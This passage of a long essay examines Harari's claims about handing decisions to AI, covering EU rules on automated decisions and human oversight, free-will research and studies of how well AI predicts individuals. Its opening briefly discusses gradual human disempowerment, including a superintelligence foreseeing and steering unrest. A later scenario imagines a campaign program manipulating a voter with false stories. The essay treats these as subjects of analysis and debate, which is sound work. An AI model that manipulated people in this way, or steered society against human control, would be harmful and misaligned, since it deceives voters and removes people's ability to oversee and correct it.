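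Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper is one of Jedlička's main targets, could reply that strikes and mutinies work only while employers and governments need people, so AI may weaken these means of resistance. Jedlička complains that the paper gives conflict only marginal attention and assumes that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. The complaint is fair, because the paper relies heavily on that assumption. Still, he doesn't show that the assumption is wrong, and he grants in a footnote that a superintelligence might foresee unrest and steer it.

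The disagreement then comes down largely to timing. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail take out their money and so make it fail. With AI, the expectation could instead prevent the outcome, because people who expect machines to take over might stop them. They have a real chance if they revolt while employers still need staff and armies still need soldiers, but they might not twenty years later. Jedlička doesn't claim to know when a revolt would happen, and he accepts that the gradual handover of decisions could continue for a long time before one.

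A voluntary handover might never provoke resistance. If a ministry uses an algorithm to assign a student to a course, she loses a choice and knows whom to blame. She has no such grievance if she asked an app for help and liked the answer. Jedlička himself expects some people to grow attached to AI systems and defend them. His mechanisms are a good reason to doubt that governments or employers could impose a handover smoothly, but they apply much less to the handover Harari describes, in which people give up their decisions because the advice is good.

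### Laws that keep a person involved

European law already limits some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a bank that lets software alone refuse someone a loan.

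The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could pay someone to approve every decision without reviewing it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. The judges looked past the formal decision-maker to what actually determined the outcome, as one might want to do in the tariff story.

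Article 22 still allows such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The article protects people fairly well from automated decisions that someone else imposes on them. It does much less to stop them from handing over decisions voluntarily, since a student who signs up for a system with standing authority over her education has presumably consented.

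The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a duty on companies that build AI. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems so that a human can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets into a university. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. Lawmakers evidently knew that a human with a veto might never use it, but an official with the legal power to overrule a system may still lack the time or confidence to do so.

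Public bodies can still refuse a technology that is cheap, popular and already on children's phones. In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The bans can do little about what pupils use at home, and they concern schoolwork rather than adult decisions. In the same year, China's education ministry was offering applicants its own AI tool. That contrast fits Jedlička's prediction that countries will take different paths, and it counts against any forecast that all countries will hand decisions to AI or that none will.

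### What would prove the sceptics wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would refute their view. In November 2025 they and members of the AI Futures Project published a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and co-ordinate at least as well as top humans, and so do virtually everything people can do, faster and at lower cost. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy such systems within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. In their guide, they also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

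High benchmark scores wouldn't count as evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. Both sides of the Asterisk statement expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks provide little evidence of whether AI can do the job in practice. That is consistent with their theory, but it also means AI could improve a great deal without the theory being tested.

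Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower predictions are easier to check. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. Being wrong about forecasting would be awkward for them, but their case could survive it, since clinicians ignored Meehl's formulas, which also forecast well. An error about persuasion would be more serious, because the external limits they rely on are only as strong as the people who enforce them. A system that could talk people into acting against their interests might also talk officials into giving it authority.

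The most telling evidence might come from malpractice law, which now helps keep doctors in charge. Courts generally judge a doctor by what competent colleagues would have done. As long as most of them use AI only for a second opinion, a doctor who obeys it blindly takes a legal risk. Once most competent doctors follow the software, a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will have to justify her decision. She would still have the right to decide, and no law would need to be repealed, but the liability that once protected her judgement would give her a strong reason to defer to the software.

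## Whether liberal democracy depends on free will

A doctor who always follows the software still has the right to overrule it, and a voter who always follows her phone still has the right to ignore it. Harari thinks liberals are wrong about what gives such rights their authority. He made the case in "The myth of freedom", a 2018 essay for The Guardian, and again that year in his interview with Nautilus. Reduced to its steps, it goes like this:

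1. Liberalism treats the free will of individuals as the ultimate source of authority.
2. Science shows that nobody has free will.
3. So liberal authority rests on a myth.

The Guardian essay traces the idea of free will to Christian theologians, who needed it to explain why God could justly punish sinners. Harari prefers liberal democracy to its rivals but faults it for a naive faith in free will, according to The Forward's *Yuval Noah Harari Thinks We Should Challenge Liberal Myths*.

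The argument works only if "free will" means the same thing in both premises. Suppose scientists have refuted the idea of choices without causes, while liberals rely on something more ordinary, such as the ability to think a choice over without someone else controlling the result. Then both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because they use "free will" in different senses.

### Libet's clock

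The most famous evidence for the second premise comes from a very small experiment by Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*. College students watched a spot of light circle a screen like the hand of a clock, once every 2.56 seconds. They let the spot complete one circle, then flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

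Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a voluntary movement. A single movement doesn't give a usable recording, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time. They got usable data from five students.

On average, the students reported that their wish to move came about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. In the series where they said they hadn't planned any of the movements, the build-up of brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles did, and so about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. When they had planned some of the movements, the build-up began about 800 milliseconds before the reported wish.

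Libet's result depends on whether people can time their own intentions. His team tested the students' timing by giving them faint pulses on the hand at random moments and asking when they had felt them. The answers were about 50 milliseconds too early on average, and correcting for that generally widened the gap between the brain activity and the reported wish to move. But the experimenters knew when each pulse occurred, whereas they had no independent way to check when a wish to move occurred. The students also reported being aware of *actually moving* some 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, which suggests that the clock times shouldn't be taken too literally.

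Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous act unconsciously, but not that people lack free will. A conscious wish that arrives 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement leaves time for a "veto", and some students reported urges that they had stopped. The veto supports free will only if it doesn't also begin unconsciously, which the experiment didn't test. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* adds that doing the right thing often requires a positive act, which a power to suppress urges can't produce.

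Libet's team also said that their findings did not rule out conscious control of acts that follow conscious deliberation. This matters for politics because few people choose a government without deliberating. Even the wrist movements in the experiment involved some conscious choice. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the students had already agreed to flex their wrists, so their brains had only to settle the exact moment.

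### Random noise and a threshold

For decades, most researchers assumed that the build-up was the brain preparing a movement it had already decided on. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation. They proposed that activity in the brain's movement system goes up and down all the time, and that a person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. In simplified form, the activity *x* changes from one moment to the next like this:

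change in *x* = (push − leak × *x*) × time step + random noise

The push comes from the instruction to move at some point soon. The leak pulls *x* back down, more strongly the higher *x* is. Together they hold the activity a little below the threshold until noise carries it across. The student has decided to move at some point, but noise largely determines when.

Random noise can look like a steady build-up when the data are selected by how they end. Suppose a share price wanders at random, and an analyst saves the previous hour of data each time it reaches £10. The average of those charts will climb towards £10, because she has left out the hours in which the price rose a little and fell back. Libet's method selected data in much the same way, since it kept only the seconds that ended in a movement.

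Schurger and his colleagues set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the build-up. They then repeated Libet's task with clicks added at random times, and told participants to press a button as fast as possible when they heard one. The model predicted that people would react fastest when their brain activity already happened to be near the threshold. The recordings matched this prediction. The quickest third of responses followed a build-up that began well before the click, although nobody could have known that a click was coming.

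If the model is right, the brain commits to moving about 150 milliseconds before the button press, almost exactly when participants reported the urge. Libet's gap then mostly disappears, because the early part of the build-up was not a decision. Schurger and colleagues admitted that they had shown only that this was possible.

The question is still open. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) had students press a space bar whenever they liked, but sometimes interrupted them with a tone. The students then had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move. The build-up of brain activity before the tone was no larger when they answered yes than when they answered no. A difference appeared only when the researchers included trials in which students had been unable to stop themselves from moving, which might explain why some earlier experiments found a difference.

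Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, found the opposite with a more natural task. Across two experiments, 51 people typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals, and a tone sometimes interrupted them between words. Activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger when they said they had been about to type. Their intentions also appeared more than a second before the estimated start of the next word. The estimate is rough because the tone disrupted the timing of that word, and in the first experiment the plausible range was 0.4 to 1.8 seconds. Thinking of the word "giraffe" is also a different sort of intention from an urge to move a finger. Still, people seem to know more about what they are going to do when the action has a purpose.

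Other experiments suggest that the build-up may be missing before choices that matter. Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice affected a real donation, and in others both charities would get the same amount either way. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the choices that made no difference, but not before those that affected a donation.

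Libet's experiment is weak evidence that unconscious processes make people's important decisions. Harari's argument is unaffected, because it rests on his claim that natural processes are determined or random but never free, not on Libet. If Schurger is right, the moment when a wrist moves depends on random noise, and Harari would reply that noise isn't freedom either. Answering him requires an account of what freedom would be, which more precise brain recordings can't provide.

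### Choosing what to want

Harari's point about unchosen desires has an influential answer from 1971, when the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people also have desires about their desires. Suppose two men are addicted to the same drug. One hates his craving and does not want to act on it, while the other is glad to have it and would try to get it back if it faded. For Frankfurt, only the second man takes the drug of his own free will, although neither chose to have the craving. On this account, a person acts freely when he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

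This is a form of compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if every choice has prior causes. People can also act over time on desires about their own desires, and *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) emphasises this when it describes freedom as a process rather than something that happens in an instant. Harari, for example, told Nautilus that he meditates for two hours every day and goes on retreats of 30 or 60 days, partly to get to know his own fears, hatreds and cravings, and that he is calmer as a result. He didn't choose his cravings, but he wanted them to have less control over him, and by his own account he partly succeeded.

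Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, would ask where the wish to meditate came from. In *Determined* (2023), he accepts that people form intentions and act on them. But he traces each intention back through that morning's hormones, the person's adolescence and childhood, and their genes and culture, and finds no cause that the person controlled. He concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise. In his view, society may restrain a dangerous person, as it keeps a car with faulty brakes off the road, but shouldn't think that the person deserves to suffer. Sapolsky considers the dispute about Libet largely irrelevant because it concerns the last second before an act, and he wants to know about everything earlier.

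Daniel Dennett thought that people who deny free will confuse having causes with having a controller. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he argued that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever state A wants. Someone with a handset controls a model plane. The wind also affects the plane, sometimes more, but it has no goal and doesn't correct the plane's course. A person's genes and upbringing are more like the wind. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017), Dennett defended a kind of free will that fits with neuroscience and still justifies praise, blame and punishment.

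Punishment is where Dennett is most vulnerable. He once compared life's unequal starts to a marathon in which some runners begin a few yards ahead, a difference that shouldn't matter after 26 miles. The philosopher Bruce Waller replied that early advantages tend to grow. A child who learns to think before acting gets better teachers, calmer friends and more practice. Lemos (2017), in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, thinks that Dennett never really answered Waller's criticisms. (A libertarian in this debate believes that some free choices have no determining cause. It has nothing to do with low taxes.)

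Lemos prefers the theory of Robert Kane, who accepted that freedom needs some indeterminism but denied that this makes it mere chance. In Kane's best-known example, a woman hurrying to an important meeting sees somebody being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. If her brain leaves the outcome open, she will act for a reason of her own whichever she does. Kane's theory is a better answer to Harari than Harari allows for when he lists only deterministic and random processes. But if everything about the woman up to that moment is compatible with both stopping and walking on, it is still hard to see what she contributes to which one happens.

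Philosophers aren't going to settle soon whether people have free will, but liberal democracy may not depend on the answer. Sapolsky and Dennett agree that people deliberate, respond to reasons and can tell a threat from an argument. They disagree about whether anyone deserves to suffer for what they did. If Sapolsky is right, a country should stop punishing people for retribution. That would be a large change to its criminal law, but it could still keep its elections, free press and courts.

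### What liberals say they rely on

Harari's first premise is a claim about liberals, and John Stuart Mill contradicts it in the opening sentence of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill writes that his subject is "not the so-called Liberty of the Will" but the limits of society's power over the individual. He thought that human actions have causes, like everything else in nature, and saw no conflict between this view and his politics.

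Mill argued for leaving people alone partly because ordinary men and women know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anybody else can, while society has to rely on general presumptions that may not fit the case. A machine that had followed one woman's health, spending and messages for ten years wouldn't need those presumptions, so this reason for letting her decide might no longer apply. Mill also wrote that each person cares most about their own well-being. That reason still applies, because the machine's owner may know exactly what is good for her and prefer to sell her something else.

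Mill's other argument is about the value of choosing. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them, even people as they were in 1859. His reason, which McCord borrowed to argue against choice engines, is that people develop judgement by using it. Mill added that somebody who lets others plan his life needs no faculty except imitation. Good advice from a machine makes this danger greater, because people are more tempted to stop thinking when their adviser is usually right. A critic can fairly object that Mill valued effortful, self-directed lives more than many people do, and that plenty of them would rather have the free time.

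The influential liberal philosopher John Rawls based equal citizenship on two capacities: a sense of justice, which lets people understand and keep to fair terms of co-operation, and the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. He called his theory "political not metaphysical", meaning that citizens could accept it whatever they believed about questions such as free will. Part of his view also matches Sapolsky's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that even the willingness to make an effort depends on fortunate family and social circumstances, and he declined to base people's shares of wealth on what they morally deserve.

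A superintelligence might have both of Rawls's capacities to a much higher degree than any human being, or at least behave as if it did. That wouldn't lower anyone's standing, because Rawls required only a minimum. He compared people who meet it to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however close they are to the edge. A Rawlsian would worry that people might lose the capacities by not using them. Someone who has let a system revise her aims since childhood may never have learned to do it herself.

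Pettit's objection to unchecked power in *Republicanism* (1997) depends even less on what people know. A master who understood his slave perfectly would have more power over him, so Pettit has a stronger reason to demand control over whoever runs a machine that knows citizens better than they know themselves.

A better-informed machine weakens only one of these arguments, Mill's claim that people know their own interests best. That is a real loss for liberals, because much everyday liberal talk relies on this claim, including the slogans Harari quotes about voters and customers. Other defences of liberal rights don't depend on it either. Zangwill, in *Yuval Harari on Human Rights and Biology*, rejects Harari's view that such rights are a myth and grounds them in human nature, which faster computers don't change much.

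### Three votes for the same mayor

Ana, Beth and Carla live in the same town, and all three vote for the candidate for mayor who promises a new hospital.

A polling firm has a program that predicted Ana's vote with 97% confidence. The firm told nobody, and Ana never heard of it.

Beth asked an assistant which candidate suited her priorities. It recommended the same one, gave its reasons, and mentioned that the hospital would probably raise local taxes. She read this, checked the figure, and agreed.

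Carla's phone showed her false stories about children dying in the old hospital. A campaign's program had detected her fear about her son's asthma and sent the stories late at night, after days when she had slept badly.

All three votes had causes, and all three women would say that they had made up their own minds. But suppose the candidate is caught taking bribes the day before the election. Ana reads the news and changes her mind, and a good program would change its prediction. Beth learns about the bribes from her assistant or the paper, and she thinks again. Carla's program responds by sending her stories that blame the scandal on people who want the hospital to fail. Ana's and Beth's votes follow the facts, but Carla votes as the campaign wishes whatever the facts are, so in Dennett's terms she has a controller.

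Prediction alone therefore doesn't make Ana less free. Frankfurt's test works less well for Carla, because the program might make her glad of her fear by leading her to see it as a sign that she is a good mother. She would then want to be moved by the desire that moves her. Frankfurt accepted that someone in this position could be acting freely. Most people will find that hard to believe, which is a reason to ask how she came to have the desire as well as whether she approves of it.

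The American philosopher Derk Pereboom uses cases like Carla's against compatibilists. He describes a man whom neuroscientists control from moment to moment, then one whom they programmed at birth, then one with a very strict upbringing, and finally one with ordinary causes in a deterministic world. If the first man isn't responsible for what he does, Pereboom sees no point in the sequence where responsibility could begin. His argument implies that Ana is no more responsible for her vote than Carla is for hers. This is a serious argument about blame, but citizens can object to the campaign whether or not Pereboom is right, because a law can stop it from sending Carla false stories, even though no law can give Ana a life without causes.

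Suppose the campaign has its program ready for Ana too. It sees that she will vote the way it wants, so it leaves her alone, but it would have started work on her if she had shown any sign of doubt. In 1969 Frankfurt described a man in a similar position and argued that he is responsible for what he does, even though he couldn't have done anything else, because the person waiting to intervene never had to. Ana's vote is her own in that sense. Pettit would still say that she has lost some of her freedom, since the campaign could override her choice whenever it liked. People can therefore lose political freedom while keeping their free will, which is probably the best reason to think that liberal democracy requires more than free will, and in some respects less.

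Beth's position is the least stable. If the company behind her assistant makes it leave out one candidate's record, her position becomes close to Carla's, and nothing on her screen looks different. If the company stays honest but Beth stops reading the reasons, nobody has manipulated her, but after ten elections she may no longer be able to judge a candidate without help.

### What happens when people stop believing in free will

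Even if Harari's philosophy is wrong, he could still be right about politics, because liberal institutions might need people to *believe* in free will, whether or not they have it. Daily contact with machines that predict their choices might destroy that belief.

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), Vohs and Schooler reported two experiments. In one, 30 students read either a passage arguing that free will is an illusion or a neutral passage, then did mental arithmetic on a computer with a supposed fault that displayed each answer unless they pressed a key. Those who had read that free will was an illusion let the computer show more answers. In the other, students marked their own tests and paid themselves for correct answers. Those who had read statements in favour of determinism took more money than they had earned.

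Later researchers mostly couldn't repeat this. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020) describes five attempts with 2,499 people in total, which were largely unsuccessful. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, then pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. In a preprint of that paper, which covers 146 experiments and 26,305 participants, reading an argument against free will lowered people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 39th percentile of those who hadn't read the argument. There was little evidence that it changed what they did afterwards.

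These results make it unlikely that books like Harari's will make their readers cheat, but they are much weaker evidence about his forecast. Reading a text for a few minutes barely shifts a belief that people have held since childhood, but a machine that correctly predicts someone's choices every day for twenty years might shift it a lot. Cheating at arithmetic is also a poor measure of whether people have stopped seeing the point of voting.

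Harari has a more practical reason for attacking belief in free will. He told Nautilus that people who hold it are the easiest to manipulate, because they assume that nobody could know them well enough to do it. Carla may well have thought so. But her mistake was underestimating how much a campaign could learn from her phone, which people can do whether or not they believe in free will. A lecture on determinism probably wouldn't have protected her, since a change in belief seems to affect behaviour so little. A label showing who had paid for the stories might have helped more, at least when she wasn't too tired to read it.

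## Whether a machine can know people better than they know themselves

The program that sent Carla frightening stories could predict when she would read them. It didn't need information about what she wanted from a mayor, or about which mayor would be better for her son. Harari doesn't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge when he claims that algorithms will know people better than they know themselves.

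A betting company may predict with 95% accuracy that a man will bet on football on Saturday night. But he wants to stop, and he has told his wife so. It is harder to say what would be good for him, because the Saturday bets may be the only thing he still does with his brother. The company can check its prediction by waiting until Sunday, but to find out what he wants, it would have to ask him, and perhaps ask again when he is calm. It could not learn from any amount of betting data how to weigh his money against his time with his brother.

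Nearly all the research on this subject tests prediction, mostly of answers to questionnaires. Researchers have usually compared the machine with friends, relatives or simple formulas, and rarely with the person being predicted.

### Facebook likes and family histories

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used Facebook likes to predict the personalities of 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends*, only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy.

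That comparison treated the volunteers' own answers as the truth, so the computer could not have beaten them. A second comparison comes closer to Harari's claim. When the researchers predicted things like drug use, political attitudes and physical health, the computer's personality judgements were more accurate for some outcomes than the volunteers' self-rated scores. But a personality score captures very little of what people know about themselves. Asking people directly whether they take drugs would reveal more about their drug use than giving them a personality questionnaire.

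Predicting what happens to people over several years has proved much harder. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams detailed data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed American children from birth. The teams tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades and evictions. Even the best predictions weren't very accurate, and they were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family, which suggests that some lives were hard to predict by any of the methods tried. The models are old, and the data came from surveys rather than phones. Still, a layoff depends on the employer as well as the employee, so a machine that knew the employee perfectly might still fail to predict it.

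### Simulated people

Language models allow a more direct test, because they can answer questions in a person's place. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. The researchers then gave a model each person's interview and survey answers, except the answers they wanted to predict, and told it to respond as that person would. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

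On questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, the model chose the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The first figure is 92% of the second, but that ratio overstates how well the model knew individuals, because giving everybody the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. Measured from that baseline, the model covered about two thirds of the distance to the participants' own consistency, which is still a lot to learn from one long conversation and a survey.

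Even a score above 79.5% wouldn't show that a model knew people better than they know themselves. A woman who wavers on a question might answer yes nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will then match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time because its answer never changes, but she presumably also knows that she leans towards yes.

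The model seems to have used what participants said to infer some of what they didn't, roughly as a good listener would. The interviews contained the answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that he probably had no supervisor at work.

The model did worse when people had to act. In five games about sharing and trust, its guesses missed participants' choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21. The model predicted that people would be more calculating about making money than they were. These games were the closest the study came to decisions with consequences, and two hours of conversation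 gave the model no advantage over guessing the average.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results for digital twins like the ones Hidalgo proposes for voters. The researchers built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, scored 0.746, so the other several hundred answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

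They did raise the correlation between twins and people, but it still averaged only 0.20. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team had reported a much higher figure because it compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that nearly everybody prefers holidays to taxes. Peng's team compared people on the same question, so a twin had to predict who liked holidays more than other people did. The tasks also differed. A two-hour interview about someone's life will often touch on religion or family, but it is less likely to reveal how they would react to an unfamiliar job advertisement.

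Newer methods have improved the twins somewhat. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a system that first picked out the past answers relevant to each task raised a small model's exact accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3%. Other results suggest that models often fail to use the information they are given. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models that were shown 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney got little or no better at predicting that person's other choices. A much simpler program, a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices, was right 82% of the time when respondents had to pick one patient.

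In the newest test, *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AI twins of 710 people who had talked to strangers on video calls. They simulated conversations between each pair's twins, then compared the results with how much the real people had said they liked each other. The correlation was 0.28. It was 0.32 when the same model read the real conversation, and an ordinary statistical model using questionnaires and each person's past ratings of other partners did about as well, at 0.33. The twins correctly predicted which of the two people had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, which could be luck.

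Training the twins to talk more like their owners made these predictions worse, so a convincing imitation may still predict its owner's choices poorly. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chat system from ten years of one researcher's messages. In 7 of 10 rounds, people who knew the researcher picked the system over a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, though ten rounds are too few to rule out chance. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the system sounded like the researcher, because the test didn't measure whether it could choose the researcher's husband or wife.

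### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.28 is easier to understand when converted into how often the machine would correctly pick which of two random people scores higher on a trait such as extraversion. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation determines that rate. A coin toss would be right half the time.

| Prediction | Correlation | Right about which of two is higher |
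|---|---|---|
| Twins' answers in new studies (Peng and colleagues) | 0.20 | 56% |
| Liking between strangers, from simulated conversations (Ye and colleagues) | 0.28 | 59% |
| Personality, judged by Facebook friends (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.49 | 66% |
| Personality, judged from Facebook likes (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.56 | 69% |

The computer's famous victory over friends therefore comes to about three extra correct answers in a hundred. (In the row on liking, the machine ranks two pairs of strangers rather than two people.)

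An adviser that is right 59% of the time can be well worth having for a company or a ministry but give one person very little reason to overrule herself. A dating company that arranges a million first meetings would produce many more good evenings with such a system than by matching people at random. The woman in Harari's example chooses between John and Paul only once, and she has met both of them, whereas the twins hadn't met anybody. Even if the figure carried over to her choice, which the study didn't test, the machine would pick the man she liked less 41% of the time.

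### When the patient cannot answer

Medicine has a long record of people predicting what someone else wants. If a patient is in a coma and left no instructions, most American states tell doctors to ask a relative or another surrogate, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices. Patients said what they would want in imagined emergencies, and their surrogates separately guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the legal next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

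The same article tested a rule based on general opinion, with no information about the individual patient. The rule assumes that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, who knew the patients well, were right 78.4% of the time.

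High percentages can hide a complete lack of personal knowledge. In one imagined stroke, described in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were 96% accurate about whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the patients wanted it, so anyone who said yes every time would have scored 97.5%. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

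Here both groups said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 95.1% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. In another scenario about joining a drug trial, kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

AI predicts people's wishes somewhat better than relatives do, at least on resuscitation. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports on three models trained with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographic facts, one used the kind of data a hospital would have, and one used richer personal information. All three predicted whether people would want resuscitation more accurately than their own partners did, with a best score of 70.6%. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues found a similar figure, 70.5%, when GPT-4 predicted choices between cancer treatments, though the patients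 were synthetic, built from real patients' answers.

A more personal system scored higher in a very small study. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to train an AI agent to decide about resuscitation for them in five scenarios, such as incurable cancer with a year or two to live. The agents agreed with their owners 86.7% of the time. The owners had told the agents their preferences first, so the result is more a measure of how well the agents applied instructions than of any hidden insight.

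*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani 2026) poses a dilemma for systems that predict a patient's wishes from her emails and messages. If the messages show what she wanted, doctors can read them instead. If they don't, the system's answer will be a plausible guess based, at best, on what similar people want. The argument is a little too simple, because a hundred small remarks can add up to good evidence even if none of them mentions a ventilator, and no doctor has time to read ten years of messages. But it is a good reason to make such a system show the remarks it relied on.

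These results support letting a machine advise the family, and perhaps giving it a larger role when there is no family. They don't show that it knows patients better than patients know themselves, because it was compared with relatives, and the patient's own answer was the standard for accuracy. If the patient is awake, the doctor can ask her. Shalowitz and colleagues also ask whether patients care more about which treatment they get or about who chooses it. A mother might want her daughter to decide, even knowing that the daughter will sometimes get it wrong.

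### Giving up a dollar to a prediction

In most of these studies, people answered without seeing the machine's guess. Outside a laboratory, people often know that a system has predicted what they will do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how that knowledge affects people's choices in four experiments with 1,305 people. The experiments were based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy.

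The participant sees two boxes, A and B, and can take both or only B. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted beforehand that she would take only B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and her choice can't change what is in box B.

Under causal reasoning, she should take both boxes, because that leaves her a dollar richer whatever is in box B. Her choice is also a sign of what the AI predicted, which is what matters in evidential reasoning. If the AI predicts well, people who take only box B will usually find it full, so by this reasoning she should take only box B.

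If the prediction has probability *p* of being right, then on the evidential view taking only box B is worth 3*p* dollars on average, and taking both boxes is worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. Taking only box B is worth more only if *p* is above two thirds.

In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined what was in the box. In the second, with 601 people, 45% gave it up when the predictor was an AI they had only read about, 42% when it was an AI they had chatted with, and 15.3% when a random generator was used. Believing that an AI had predicted their choice therefore led roughly 15 to 30 people in every hundred to give up the dollar. The others who gave it up might have done so anyway, perhaps out of confusion or for fun.

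The "AI" made no real predictions. In the first experiment, it always put $3 in box B, so everyone who left box A behind lost a dollar for nothing. Participants in the second experiment had no information about the AI's accuracy, but on average they estimated it at about 62%. That is below two thirds, so even by evidential reasoning, someone with the average belief should have taken both boxes. People who gave up the dollar didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who kept it. Beliefs about free will made no difference to the choice, and people who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar.

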